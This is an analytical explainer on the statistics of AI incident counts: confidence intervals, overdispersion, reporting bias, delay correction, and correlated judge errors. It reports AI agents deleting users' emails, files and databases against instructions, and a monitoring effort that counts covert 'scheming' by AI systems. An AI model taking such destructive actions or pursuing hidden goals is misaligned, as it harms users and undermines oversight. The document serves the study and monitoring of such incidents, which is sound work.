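The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × standard error) to the ratio multiplied by it.

Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, and the next roundup counts 148 from May to July. The ratio of the counts is 1.36, but the second period is three days longer, so the ratio of the daily rates is 1.31. The standard error of the rate ratio's logarithm is 0.126, which gives a 95% interval of 1.03 to 1.68 for the ratio.

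An exact version of the comparison uses the binomial distribution. If the rate stayed the same, each of the 257 entries had a 92/181 chance of falling in the second period, because that period covers 92 of the 181 days. The expected number is then about 131, and the probability of a count at least as far from it as the observed 148 is about 0.03. However, the rise would be nonsignificant if the variance were only a quarter larger than the Poisson model assumes. That much extra variation is plausible because the roundups date entries by when editors add them, and some entries describe older events.

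Small counts give wide intervals. Detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 25 expected incidents in the first period and 50 in the second, even if the Poisson model is right. The formula does not work when one period has zero incidents. The analyst can then use an upper bound of 3 on the expected number of incidents in that period, which is the rule of three applied to counts.

### How the Loss of Control Observatory counts incidents

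The most detailed published series of this kind comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's prototype, which searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the AI system's users or developers intend. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an AI agent openly ignoring an instruction and deleting files.

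The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap model discarded most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9, and the last stage removed duplicates among posts that scored at least 5. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake.

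| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed pre-screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports (5 points or more) | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

To validate the judge, two experts scored 52 posts. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.70. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements lower the value more than small ones. Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, the highest of nine models, and its agreement with its own repeated runs was 0.98.

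The 52 posts were chosen deliberately, so these scores don't show how often the judge errs in a stream where one post in 200 qualifies. If it wrongly accepted only 0.1% of the 183,420 posts, that would account for about 180 of the 895 credible reports. The count also depends on the judge's strictness, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. But the same model scored the posts from all five months, so a change of judge can't explain growth within that period.

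### Why incidents cluster

A single event can produce many reports. In one case, an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted a user's emails, and 112 of the 895 credible reports were about it. If events occur independently and an event produces *m* posts, the variance of the number of posts divided by its mean is

Σm² / Σm

with both sums running over the events. The group sizes that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list put this at about 15, if the remaining incidents produced one or two posts each. A month with 300 such posts would have a standard error of about 67, compared with 17 under the Poisson model. Without the email deletion, the ratio would be only about 1.5, so one viral story accounts for nearly all the extra variance.

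The Observatory therefore counts incidents rather than posts. Its software first grouped posts with similar summaries, which reduced 895 reports to 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, as long as the texts were at least slightly similar, which left 690. A review of all groups with three or more posts raised the total to 698. (The paper calls this a manual review but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.)

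Some duplicates remained in the count. The software had merged five posts about the coding company Replit, and the review split them into five incidents. According to the paper, one post was a later report of a database deletion covered in another post, one was a follow-up to an already reported codebase wipe, and one was a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. The five posts probably describe two Replit incidents. In July 2025, three months before the series begins, Fortune reported what looks like the same database deletion.

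The software also made the opposite error, merging separate incidents into one. Claude caused six users to lose data in unrelated ways, and the software counted these losses as one incident until the review separated them. The review did not cover groups of two posts, so any false merges there were left uncorrected. False merges are more likely in busy months, when more incidents involve the same product and action, so they would make growth look slightly smaller than it was.

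Even perfect deduplication would leave some clustering, because separate incidents can share a cause. An update that makes a coding agent more likely to delete files affects all its users at once. According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of the cases recorded this year, and many developers rely on the same few tools.

Publicity is another possible cause. A user who reads a viral post about an agent deleting emails may recognise a similar experience and report it. A news story about incidents can also be counted as an incident. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The monitor's automatic labelling classified this news story about the Observatory's July count as an additional AI incident, although the story covered more than 300 events. The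 OECD also notes that several articles can cover one event.

### Overdispersion and the negative binomial model

Clustering leads to overdispersion, variation in counts larger than a simple random model predicts. The simplest correction is to estimate how many times larger than the mean the variance is, then multiply the Poisson standard error by the square root of that number. With *n* counts and a fitted model that has *k* parameters and predicts μ for each count, the estimate is

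dispersion = [1 / (n − k)] × Σ (y − μ)² / μ

A dispersion of 1 matches the Poisson model. With a dispersion of 5, a count of 300 has an effective sample size of 60.

The negative binomial model also explains where the extra variance comes from. It assumes that the expected count itself varies, following a gamma distribution, and that the observed count is then a Poisson draw. If *c* is the standard deviation of the expected count as a fraction of its mean μ,

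variance = μ + c²μ²

The second term is negligible for small counts and dominates for large ones. If conditions differ from month to month with a *c* of 13%, a count that averages 2 has almost exactly the Poisson variance, but one that averages 232 has a variance about five times its mean. For two periods of equal length, the standard error of the log ratio becomes

√(1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + 2c²)

The last term does not depend on the number of incidents. With a *c* of 13%, the 95% interval always extends at least from the ratio divided by 1.43 to the ratio multiplied by 1.43. Searching Reddit as well as X would find more incidents but wouldn't remove this uncertainty if the same conditions affect both sites.

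A short series gives little information about its own dispersion. If an analyst fits a trend line to six monthly counts and estimates a dispersion of 5, the 95% interval for the true value runs from roughly 1.8 to 41.

### The rise from 65 to 319

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of their series and 319 in the last 32, a rate ratio of 4.9. The Poisson interval for this ratio is 3.8 to 6.4.

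Two tests of the difference used daily counts. The Mann–Whitney test compares every day in the first window with every day in the last. The later day had more incidents in 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs, with ties counting half. Welch's t-test, which compares the average daily counts, gave a *t* of 10.3. Both p-values are below 10⁻¹¹. The *t* value also implies a standard error 1.26 times as large as the Poisson model would give, which corresponds to a dispersion of about 1.6 (1.26 squared).

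A Poisson regression on all 152 days estimated growth of 47% a month, with a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴². This estimate doesn't depend on comparing two windows, but it assumes steady exponential growth.

To check whether people were simply posting more about AI, the paper uses two comparison series from X over the same windows. Posts that passed pre-screening rose from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of 1.7. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose from 151,683 to 192,479, a factor of 1.3 (an appendix gives 1.39). Controlling for both series in the regression lowers the estimated growth to about 27% a month (p = 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰).

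The comparison series rule out some simple explanations for the rise. If the judge had wrongly accepted a constant share of posts, false incidents would have grown 1.7 times, in line with the posts it scored, far less than the observed 4.9 times. But the series can't rule out that users started posting better evidence, such as screenshots of agents at work. The paper acknowledges this and also mentions wider use of agents, so the rise doesn't establish a growing tendency to scheme.

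The daily counts had a dispersion of 1.80, which the paper describes as mild. It reports a p-value of 0.006 after refitting the regression with a negative binomial model and concludes that the finding is robust. The result is still significant, but the evidence is much weaker than the Poisson p-values suggest. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 1.80 would only have raised the Poisson p-value of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the new model must have changed the estimated slope or its uncertainty considerably more. The paper doesn't specify whether the refit included the comparison series.

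These tests all assume that daily counts are uncorrelated. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and shrinks as days get further apart, the variance of a monthly total is nearly three times what it would be if days were independent. Together with a daily dispersion of 1.80, this makes the monthly variance about five times the mean. The interval for the rise widens to between 2.7 and 8.9, so chance is still a poor explanation for the rise.

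The choice of end months affects the size of the rise more than its significance. Comparing the first and last months of the data is reasonable, but the series happened to end near a peak. In June, the Observatory recorded 158 incidents, or 5.3 a day. The same comparison ending in June would have given a ratio of 2.6, provided the method had not changed. If incidents had grown 47% a month from the end of February, there would have been more than 60 a day by mid-July. The actual July average was 9.9, so even a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴² did not guarantee that the growth would continue.

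### The rise from June to July

The July figure comes from a CLTR report of 28 August, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The incident count rose from 158 in June to 306 in July, a ratio of 1.94, or 1.87 after adjusting for July's extra day. The Poisson interval for the unadjusted ratio runs from about 1.6 to 2.35. If the variance is five times the mean, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.0, which still excludes a ratio of 1 but includes a rise of only about 30%.

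July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, practically the same as the 10.0 a day in the earlier paper, which counted 319 incidents over 32 days. Press coverage described July as a record, but the record was for the 30 days to 7 August, for which IT之家 reports 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March, which corresponds to about 315 incidents if that figure is also a 30-day average. The ratio of the two peaks is then 1.07, with a Poisson interval from 0.92 to 1.25, so the record could easily be sampling noise.

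These numbers can be explained without a change of method, but a change remains possible. Like the earlier paper, Eastern Eye describes a reliance on reports from X, and IT之家 mentions no new method. But IT之家 doesn't name the judge model, and three quarters of the earlier incidents were right at the threshold. A new judge model that scored posts slightly higher could have raised the count without any change in the posts. CLTR also cautions that use and reporting habits affect the counts, according to *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026).

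How strong the evidence for a rise in July is depends mainly on the dispersion:

| Variance divided by mean | 65 to 319 incidents (ratio 4.9) | 158 to 306 incidents (ratio 1.94) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 3.8 to 6.4 | 1.6 to 2.35 |
| 1.8 (estimate from daily counts) | 3.4 to 7.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.7 to 8.9 | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| 26 | 1.3 to 19 | 0.7 to 5.2 |

The value of 26 assumes that the underlying rate was constant from February to July, and that the counts of 319 incidents in 32 days, 158 in June and 306 in July varied randomly around it. Three counts are a very poor basis for an estimate, and the assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because real lulls and surges would produce the same pattern. Still, the rate halved between March and June and then almost doubled in a month, which is a reason to doubt the narrower intervals. The rise since October remains significant in every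 row, but the rise from June to July does not.

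## Separating more harm from more use and more reporting

A statistical test can show that a rise in incident counts is too large to be chance, but it can't show whether AI systems became more harmful. The expected count is the product of three quantities:

expected count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of being reported

Exposure is the amount of use, or number of opportunities, in which a harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. Mengesha and colleagues break it into six filters. Someone has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, keep a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as in scope. If 70% of events passed each filter, about 12% would reach the database. If 75% passed each filter, the count would be about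 50% higher with no change in harm.

### One count, three unknowns

Suppose a database lists 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next. These invented numbers show four possible explanations:

| | Uses (millions) | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Incidents listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First year** | 10 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| **Second year: more use** | 20 | 100 | 10% | 200 |
| **Second year: more harm per use** | 10 | 200 | 10% | 200 |
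| **Second year: more reporting** | 10 | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| **Second year: safer systems, more use and reporting** | 40 | 25 | 20% | 200 |

The counts fit all four scenarios equally well, including the last, in which harm per use fell by three quarters. Larger counts wouldn't help tell the scenarios apart.

Now suppose a separate source shows that use quadrupled. Reported incidents per use therefore halved, but harm per use and the reporting probability are still unknown. If the analyst also knows that the reporting probability stayed the same, harm per use must have halved too. Without data on use, a stable reporting probability would show only that total harm doubled.

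In a count regression, analysts usually include exposure as an offset, a term whose coefficient they fix at 1:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b × t

The slope *b* then describes the trend in reported harm per unit of exposure. Any error in the exposure series directly affects this trend. If use grew by a factor of 2.5 and the analyst enters 3, harm per use will look 17% lower than it is.

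### Two databases with different totals

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025. If AI use grew by more than 55%, reported incidents per use fell. The whole rise could also be explained by more reporting, if the probability of an incident being reported rose from, say, 10% to 15.5%.

The OECD's monitor counted more incidents in January 2026 than the AI Incident Database lists for all of 2025. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 that month, when the six-month average was 326. The OECD uses software to collect news in many languages, while human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database, which leans towards English-language coverage.

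Mengesha and colleagues warn that the OECD's software can count later articles about the same event as new incidents because it groups articles within a rolling four-day window. In the OECD's data, they found 8 entries on US chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

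Stanford HAI notes that both databases show a sharp increase. The two probably share many news sources, and a surge of press interest in AI would raise the counts in both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Late entries

Voice&Data reports a lower total for 2025, citing an analysis by the cybersecurity publication Cybernews that found 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database. That analysis appeared in January 2026, before Stanford HAI's figure of 362. The totals probably differ because editors kept adding incidents from 2025 after the year ended, though neither source specifies whether it assigns incidents to years by the date they happened or the date they were entered.

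The database's own newsletter shows how long such additions continue. Atherton lists the 148 entries that editors added from May to July 2026, nearly all with the date of the incident:

| Date of the incident | Entries added in May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2024 or earlier | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

Only 38% of the entries describe events from the month in which editors added them. If the count of 362 for 2025 didn't yet include the 41 late entries, that year's total had passed 400 by the end of July.

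Both ways of dating incidents can mislead. A count by date of entry partly measures how hard the editors worked. Atherton searched Kosovo's local press for older cases, and 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Without those 15, the rise in the daily rate since the previous newsletter falls from 31% to 18%, and the 95% Poisson interval for the ratio of the two rates (0.92 to 1.52) includes no change.

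Counts by date of incident are always too low for recent months, because many incidents have not reached the database yet. The list contains 28 incidents from May, 13 from June and 15 from July, compared with an average of 30 a month in 2025. A chart of these numbers would make it look as if AI incidents had halved over the summer.

The easiest way to account for late entries is to compare totals counted equally long after each year ended. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) gave a total of 233 for 2024, and the next edition repeats that number. If nobody updated it, that edition's totals for 2024 and 2025 both date from a few months after the year ended and lack late entries, so the comparison is fairly even. Comparing an updated total of 403 for 2025 with the old 233 would overstate the growth.

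### How delay correction works

Delay correction, also called nowcasting, uses older months to estimate how many reports are still missing from recent ones. Suppose a database is three months old and has these cumulative counts:

| Month of incident | Entered in the same month | Entered by one month later | Entered by two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| February | 12 | 24 | not yet known |
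| March | 9 | not yet known | not yet known |

The latest totals are 25 for January, 24 for February and 9 for March, but most of the drop in March disappears after adjusting for late reports. The combined count for January and February doubled from 22 to 44 in the month after the incidents, and the January count then grew by a further factor of 1.25. Applying these factors gives 24 × 1.25 = 30 for February and 9 × 2 × 1.25 = 22.5 for March.

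The correction multiplies the noise along with the count. Nine incidents have a Poisson standard error of 3, so the corrected March figure has a standard error of at least 7.5, and uncertainty in the correction factors would increase it. The method also assumes that reporting delays stay the same, and a deliberate search for old cases like the one in Kosovo violates that assumption. It cannot correct for incidents that nobody ever reports.

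When delays are long, the correction can't do much for the latest months. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found an average delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving vehicles. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that average, only 16% of incidents are in the database after 30 days, so the correction has to multiply the count by about six.

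Mengesha and colleagues' software instead excludes the last three months by default. This is simpler, but three months may be too short, since at least 36% of the entries in Atherton's list took four months or more to arrive.

### A framework for harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, then comparing how fast each grows. The analyst starts with a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The question "Are chatbots becoming more dangerous?" doesn't qualify because it leaves out who is at risk and what to count.

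Next, the analyst estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

- **Tier 1:** an authoritative source that measures the quantity directly, such as mandatory crash reports.
- **Tier 2:** a combination of partial sources, or proxies.
- **Tier 3:** a plausible range from experts.
- **Tier 4:** no estimate. This applies when the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

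Incident databases mainly supply a lower bound on harm. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines the confidence in the result, which falls into one of four classes:

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rises** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falls** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish one of the trends, the question can't be classified. This happened with cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition and deepfake investment scams. Exposure to deliberate harm is particularly hard to estimate because attackers don't publish how often they attempt attacks.

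The scam case also shows that victims may report only a small share of a harm. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation. An increase in that share to 7.3% would account for the whole rise.

### Harmful chatbot conversations

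The main worked example is the number of conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

No source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate them from proxies. They use ChatGPT's weekly users, the share of those users in the US and OpenAI's share of chatbot web traffic to estimate that about 34 million people in the US used chatbots weekly in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They apply this rate to all chatbots and add up the weeks, which gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

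OpenAI also published results on how often its models responded undesirably in challenging conversations of this kind. The estimated rates are 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October. Multiplying these rates by exposure gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so harm per conversation fell by a little under half and the classification is "mitigating".

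Harm is calculated as exposure multiplied by the undesired share, so the two trends are not independent. Dividing harm by exposure cancels the user numbers, except for their effect on how much each month counts. The fall in harm per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's response rates, some of which Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate from graphs. The figures also come from deliberately difficult conversations, so the true number of harmful conversations could be much lower in both years.

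Applying OpenAI's rates to other companies is less of a problem for the trend. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 60% of the traffic. Even if every other chatbot had responded badly 60% of the time throughout 2025, the overall share of bad responses would have been about 44%, well below the 60% assumed for 2024. The growth in exposure is less certain than it looks, because the 0.15% figure is from October 2025 and the calculation applies it to both years. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over that time, exposure grew more than threefold.

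Yearly totals also don't show that harm fell in the second half of 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. Total harm was higher in 2025 as a whole, but by December the weekly number was close to its January 2024 level, despite seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

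### How the framework calculates its weights

The framework gives the self-harm case weights of 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". These weights differ from the probabilities that the stated uncertainties imply.

The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor *u*. The framework treats the true value as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, with a 95% interval from the estimate divided by *u* to the estimate multiplied by *u*. The standard deviation on the log scale is

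σ = ln(u) / 1.96

Here *u* is 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, both rough judgments, so σ is 0.354 for harm and 0.207 for exposure. The log change in harm per conversation is ln(4/2.4) − ln(12/4) = −0.59. Its standard deviation is √(2 × 0.354² + 2 × 0.207²) = 0.58, because the harm and exposure estimates each have an error in both years. Under the framework, changes within 0.05 of zero count as flat.

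Under this distribution, there is an 82% probability that harm per conversation fell, a 14% probability that it rose and a 4% probability that it was flat. Because exposure almost certainly rose, these probabilities are also the raw weights for "mitigating", "escalating" and "unclassifiable", respectively.

An appendix describes a further adjustment. For each trend, the framework subtracts the smaller directional probability from the larger. The result is about 0.69 for harm per conversation (0.82 − 0.14) and almost 1 for exposure. Their product, 0.69, becomes the total weight of the four trajectories, and "unclassifiable" gets the rest. Dividing 0.69 in the ratio 82 to 14 gives about 59% for "mitigating" and 10% for "escalating", which matches the published figures to within rounding.

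Mengesha and colleagues introduced the adjustment because without it, a trend equally likely to go up or down would get almost no "unclassifiable" weight. That concern is sensible, but the 14% chance of a rise already lowers the weight of "mitigating", and the adjustment subtracts it a second time. The 58.6% figure therefore understates the probability, given the inputs, that chatbots became safer per conversation.

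The weights also depend on other choices:

| Calculation | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| Without the adjustment | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Without the adjustment, exposure errors cancel | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| With the adjustment, uncertainty factor of 3 for harm | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The framework samples harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate contains the exposure estimate. Under the third row's assumption, the factor of 2 for harm already includes the exposure error, which then cancels in the ratio. With a slightly more cautious guess about harm, as in the last row, "unclassifiable" would become the most likely class.

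### Self-driving vehicles

The framework works better when reporting is mandatory and a separate data series measures exposure. US companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles.

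The mileage for 2025 is extrapolated from the robotaxi company Waymo's total of about 170 million miles since it began. Two estimates put Waymo's share of the industry at 49% and 68%, and Mengesha and colleagues used the average. If the share were 68%, the industry would have driven about 137 million miles in 2025, and the rate would be 7.5. The rate would still have improved, but by less.

Researchers can also use mandatory reports to check what an incident database can show by itself. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the risk switches between unobserved states, and assigned each month to one of six states. They compared the results with those from collision reports that companies testing self-driving vehicles must file with California's Department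 of Motor Vehicles.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.062:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two sources agreed only about 15% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The database also showed just two of the five points at which the California data changed level.

This is strong evidence against inferring monthly phases from the incident database, but reporting bias is only one possible cause. The database averaged 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, and 57% of months had none, so there would have been very little data for fitting a six-state model even if reporting had been perfect. The database also covers incidents outside California.

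Abraham and colleagues add that experts reading the same data found changes that the statistics missed. They conclude that the models should inform expert judgment rather than replace it. That seems reasonable, but experts who know the history of self-driving cars may recognise its turning points from memory, so their success is weaker evidence of how much information the database contains.

The same study applies the approach to deepfakes, where no mandatory reports exist. It measures exposure by the popularity of eight open-source projects on the software site GitHub, and uses Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention. It finds one jump in March 2022, after which risk stayed higher for 43 months. But harm from deepfakes also leads people to search for them, so adjusting for searches can remove part of a real increase. The GitHub measure would also miss a shift towards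 commercial tools.

### Sorting incidents by type

Trends by type of incident also depend on how incidents are classified. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by kind of risk and severity. According to TIME, the results suggest that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while harmful interactions between people and AI systems became more common.

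MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two human reviewers and eight models classified 10 incidents. Agreement between the two humans, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act. On the EU scale, four models agreed with the human consensus less than random ratings would have. After the researchers revised the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five classification schemes.

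The revision used the same 10 incidents as the final test, so the result probably overstates how well the new instructions will work on other incidents. The sample is also so small that a model that classified 8 of 10 incidents correctly would have a 95% Wilson interval from 49% to 94%. MIT acknowledges both problems and plans a larger study with separate test incidents. It also intends to reclassify the whole database with the new model so that the change of classifier doesn't affect the trends.

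### When reporting bias cancels

If the probability that an incident is reported stays constant, it doesn't affect percentage growth, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. This is a strong assumption for voluntary databases. They report that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. The reporting probability can change noticeably if a few of these contributors become more active or an editor searches one country's press. Public interest in AI has probably raised it as well. Comparisons also need the same search method, the same definition of an incident, and totals that have had the same amount of time to accumulate reports.

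Even if every kind of incident has a constant reporting probability, the overall probability can change with the mix. Suppose that a database catches 50% of dramatic incidents, such as fatal crashes, and 1% of less visible ones, such as unfair credit decisions:

| | Dramatic incidents | Less visible incidents | Total harms | Incidents listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First year** | 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
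| **Second year** | 100 | 8,000 | 8,100 | 50 + 80 = 130 |

The number of harms rises by 56%, but the incident count falls by 13%. Analysts can avoid this error by tracking each kind of incident separately, but this splits an already small count into even smaller ones.

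## Indicators whose measurement errors are correlated

Developers usually report several safety indicators at once, and readers tend to treat agreement between them as confirmation. If the rates of dangerous instructions, abusive replies and policy violations all rise in the same month, whether this suggests that the system got worse depends on why they rose together. Their true values may be related, for example because a new model complies more readily with every kind of harmful request, but their errors may be related too. An indicator's error is the reported rate minus the true rate, so it includes sampling noise and wrong verdicts. Indicators that share prompts, transcripts or a judge share some of these errors, and incident databases that rely on the same news sources have a similar problem.

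Two indicators can rise and fall together because the qualities they measure are related or because their measurement errors are, and a raw correlation mixes the two. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five criteria each. A judge's scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, largely because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After a statistical model removed the effects of overall essay quality and judge strictness, the average correlation was 0.26. This remaining correlation measures halo, the tendency of a general impression to influence separate scores. The estimate of halo also depends on the statistical model used. For the same human raters, it was 0.00 to 0.26 in one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

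### Two criteria scored on the same attempts

For two success rates from the same attempts, analysts can calculate how much of the sampling noise is shared. Suppose a judge checks each response for two things. Let *x* be 1 if the response meets the first criterion and 0 otherwise, and let *z* do the same for the second. The criteria have success rates p₁ and p₂, and a share p₁₂ of responses meets both. The product *xz* is 1 only when a response meets both criteria, so its average is p₁₂, and the covariance within one attempt is p₁₂ − p₁p₂. If different attempts are independent, averaging over *n* of them divides this by *n*:

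error covariance = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / n

Dividing by the two standard errors turns the covariance into a correlation, and *n* cancels:

error correlation = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Suppose that 10 of 100 responses contain dangerous details, 15 comply with the harmful request and 8 do both. The covariance is (0.08 − 0.015) / 100 = 0.00065, and the standard errors are 3.0 and 3.6 percentage points, so the correlation between the errors is about 0.61. A larger test would shrink both standard errors but leave the correlation unchanged.

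The correlation can also be negative. If the criteria exclude each other, as "fully refused" and "fully complied" do, p₁₂ is zero and the covariance is −p₁p₂/n. If the two indicators share only *m* of their n₁ and n₂ attempts, the covariance is m(p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / (n₁n₂), so two tests of 100 attacks that share half their attacks have half the correlation they would have if they shared all of them. With several tries per prompt, the analyst should calculate both rates for each prompt, then divide the covariance of these rates across prompts by the number of prompts.

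Under the Poisson model, the covariance between two databases' incident counts is the expected number of incidents that both databases list. If they list 100 and 150 incidents, with 60 in common, the correlation is 60 / √(100 × 150), about 0.49.

### Averages and differences

Correlated errors make averages less precise and differences more precise. If *k* indicators each have a standard error *s* and every pair has an error correlation ρ,

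standard error of the average = s × √( (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k )

standard error of the difference between two = s × √( 2(1 − ρ) )

Suppose a developer averages ten indicators into a safety index. If each indicator has a standard error of 3 points and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the index has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 0.95 if the errors were independent. Adding more indicators of the same kind barely reduces the index's standard error, which cannot fall below s√ρ, where s is the standard error of each indicator and ρ is the correlation. Here that limit is 2.3 points. The correlation makes the difference between two indicators more precise, with a standard error of 2.7 points instead of 4.2.

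Wrongly assuming independence can easily change a conclusion. If the index rises by 4 points between two rounds with separate prompts, this assumption gives a *z* of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.003, while the correct calculation gives a *z* of 1.2 and a p-value of 0.24. The same assumption can also make the error of the difference between two indicators look too large, so a developer who wants to know whether a model is more vulnerable to cyber misuse than to fraud may miss a clear answer.

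The ten indicators are worth about 1.6 independent ones by the effective sample size formula for repeated tries. The same formula applies to a panel of judges that score the same responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the verdicts of ten small open judges with trusted labels and found an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of better judges were no more independent. On 300 pairs of responses from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.60, so these three judges from three companies were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

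These figures describe the precision of the average error rate, as Hossain and colleagues point out, and don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. But they do affect significance tests. In up to 28% of the simulated comparisons, a test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that counted each pair of responses once did not.

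*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result, with nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *RoPoLL* (2026) measures correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges and concludes that no panel of this kind can be equivalent to more than 1.4 to 2 independent judges. However, those seem to be correlations between scores rather than errors. If so, the limit is probably too low, because even perfect judges would have correlated scores when some responses are better than others.

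### One new wording, six apparent increases

A change of judge can move many indicators at once. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under 12 differently worded instructions, all with the same definition of harm. This table compares two of the wordings, which also had the same structure and gave the judge a similar expert persona:

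| Model | Harmful responses, second wording | Harmful responses, third wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 33.3% | +20.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 18.7% | +13.9 points |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 21.1% | +12.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 12.1% | +8.2 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 4.2% | +3.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | +2.0 points |

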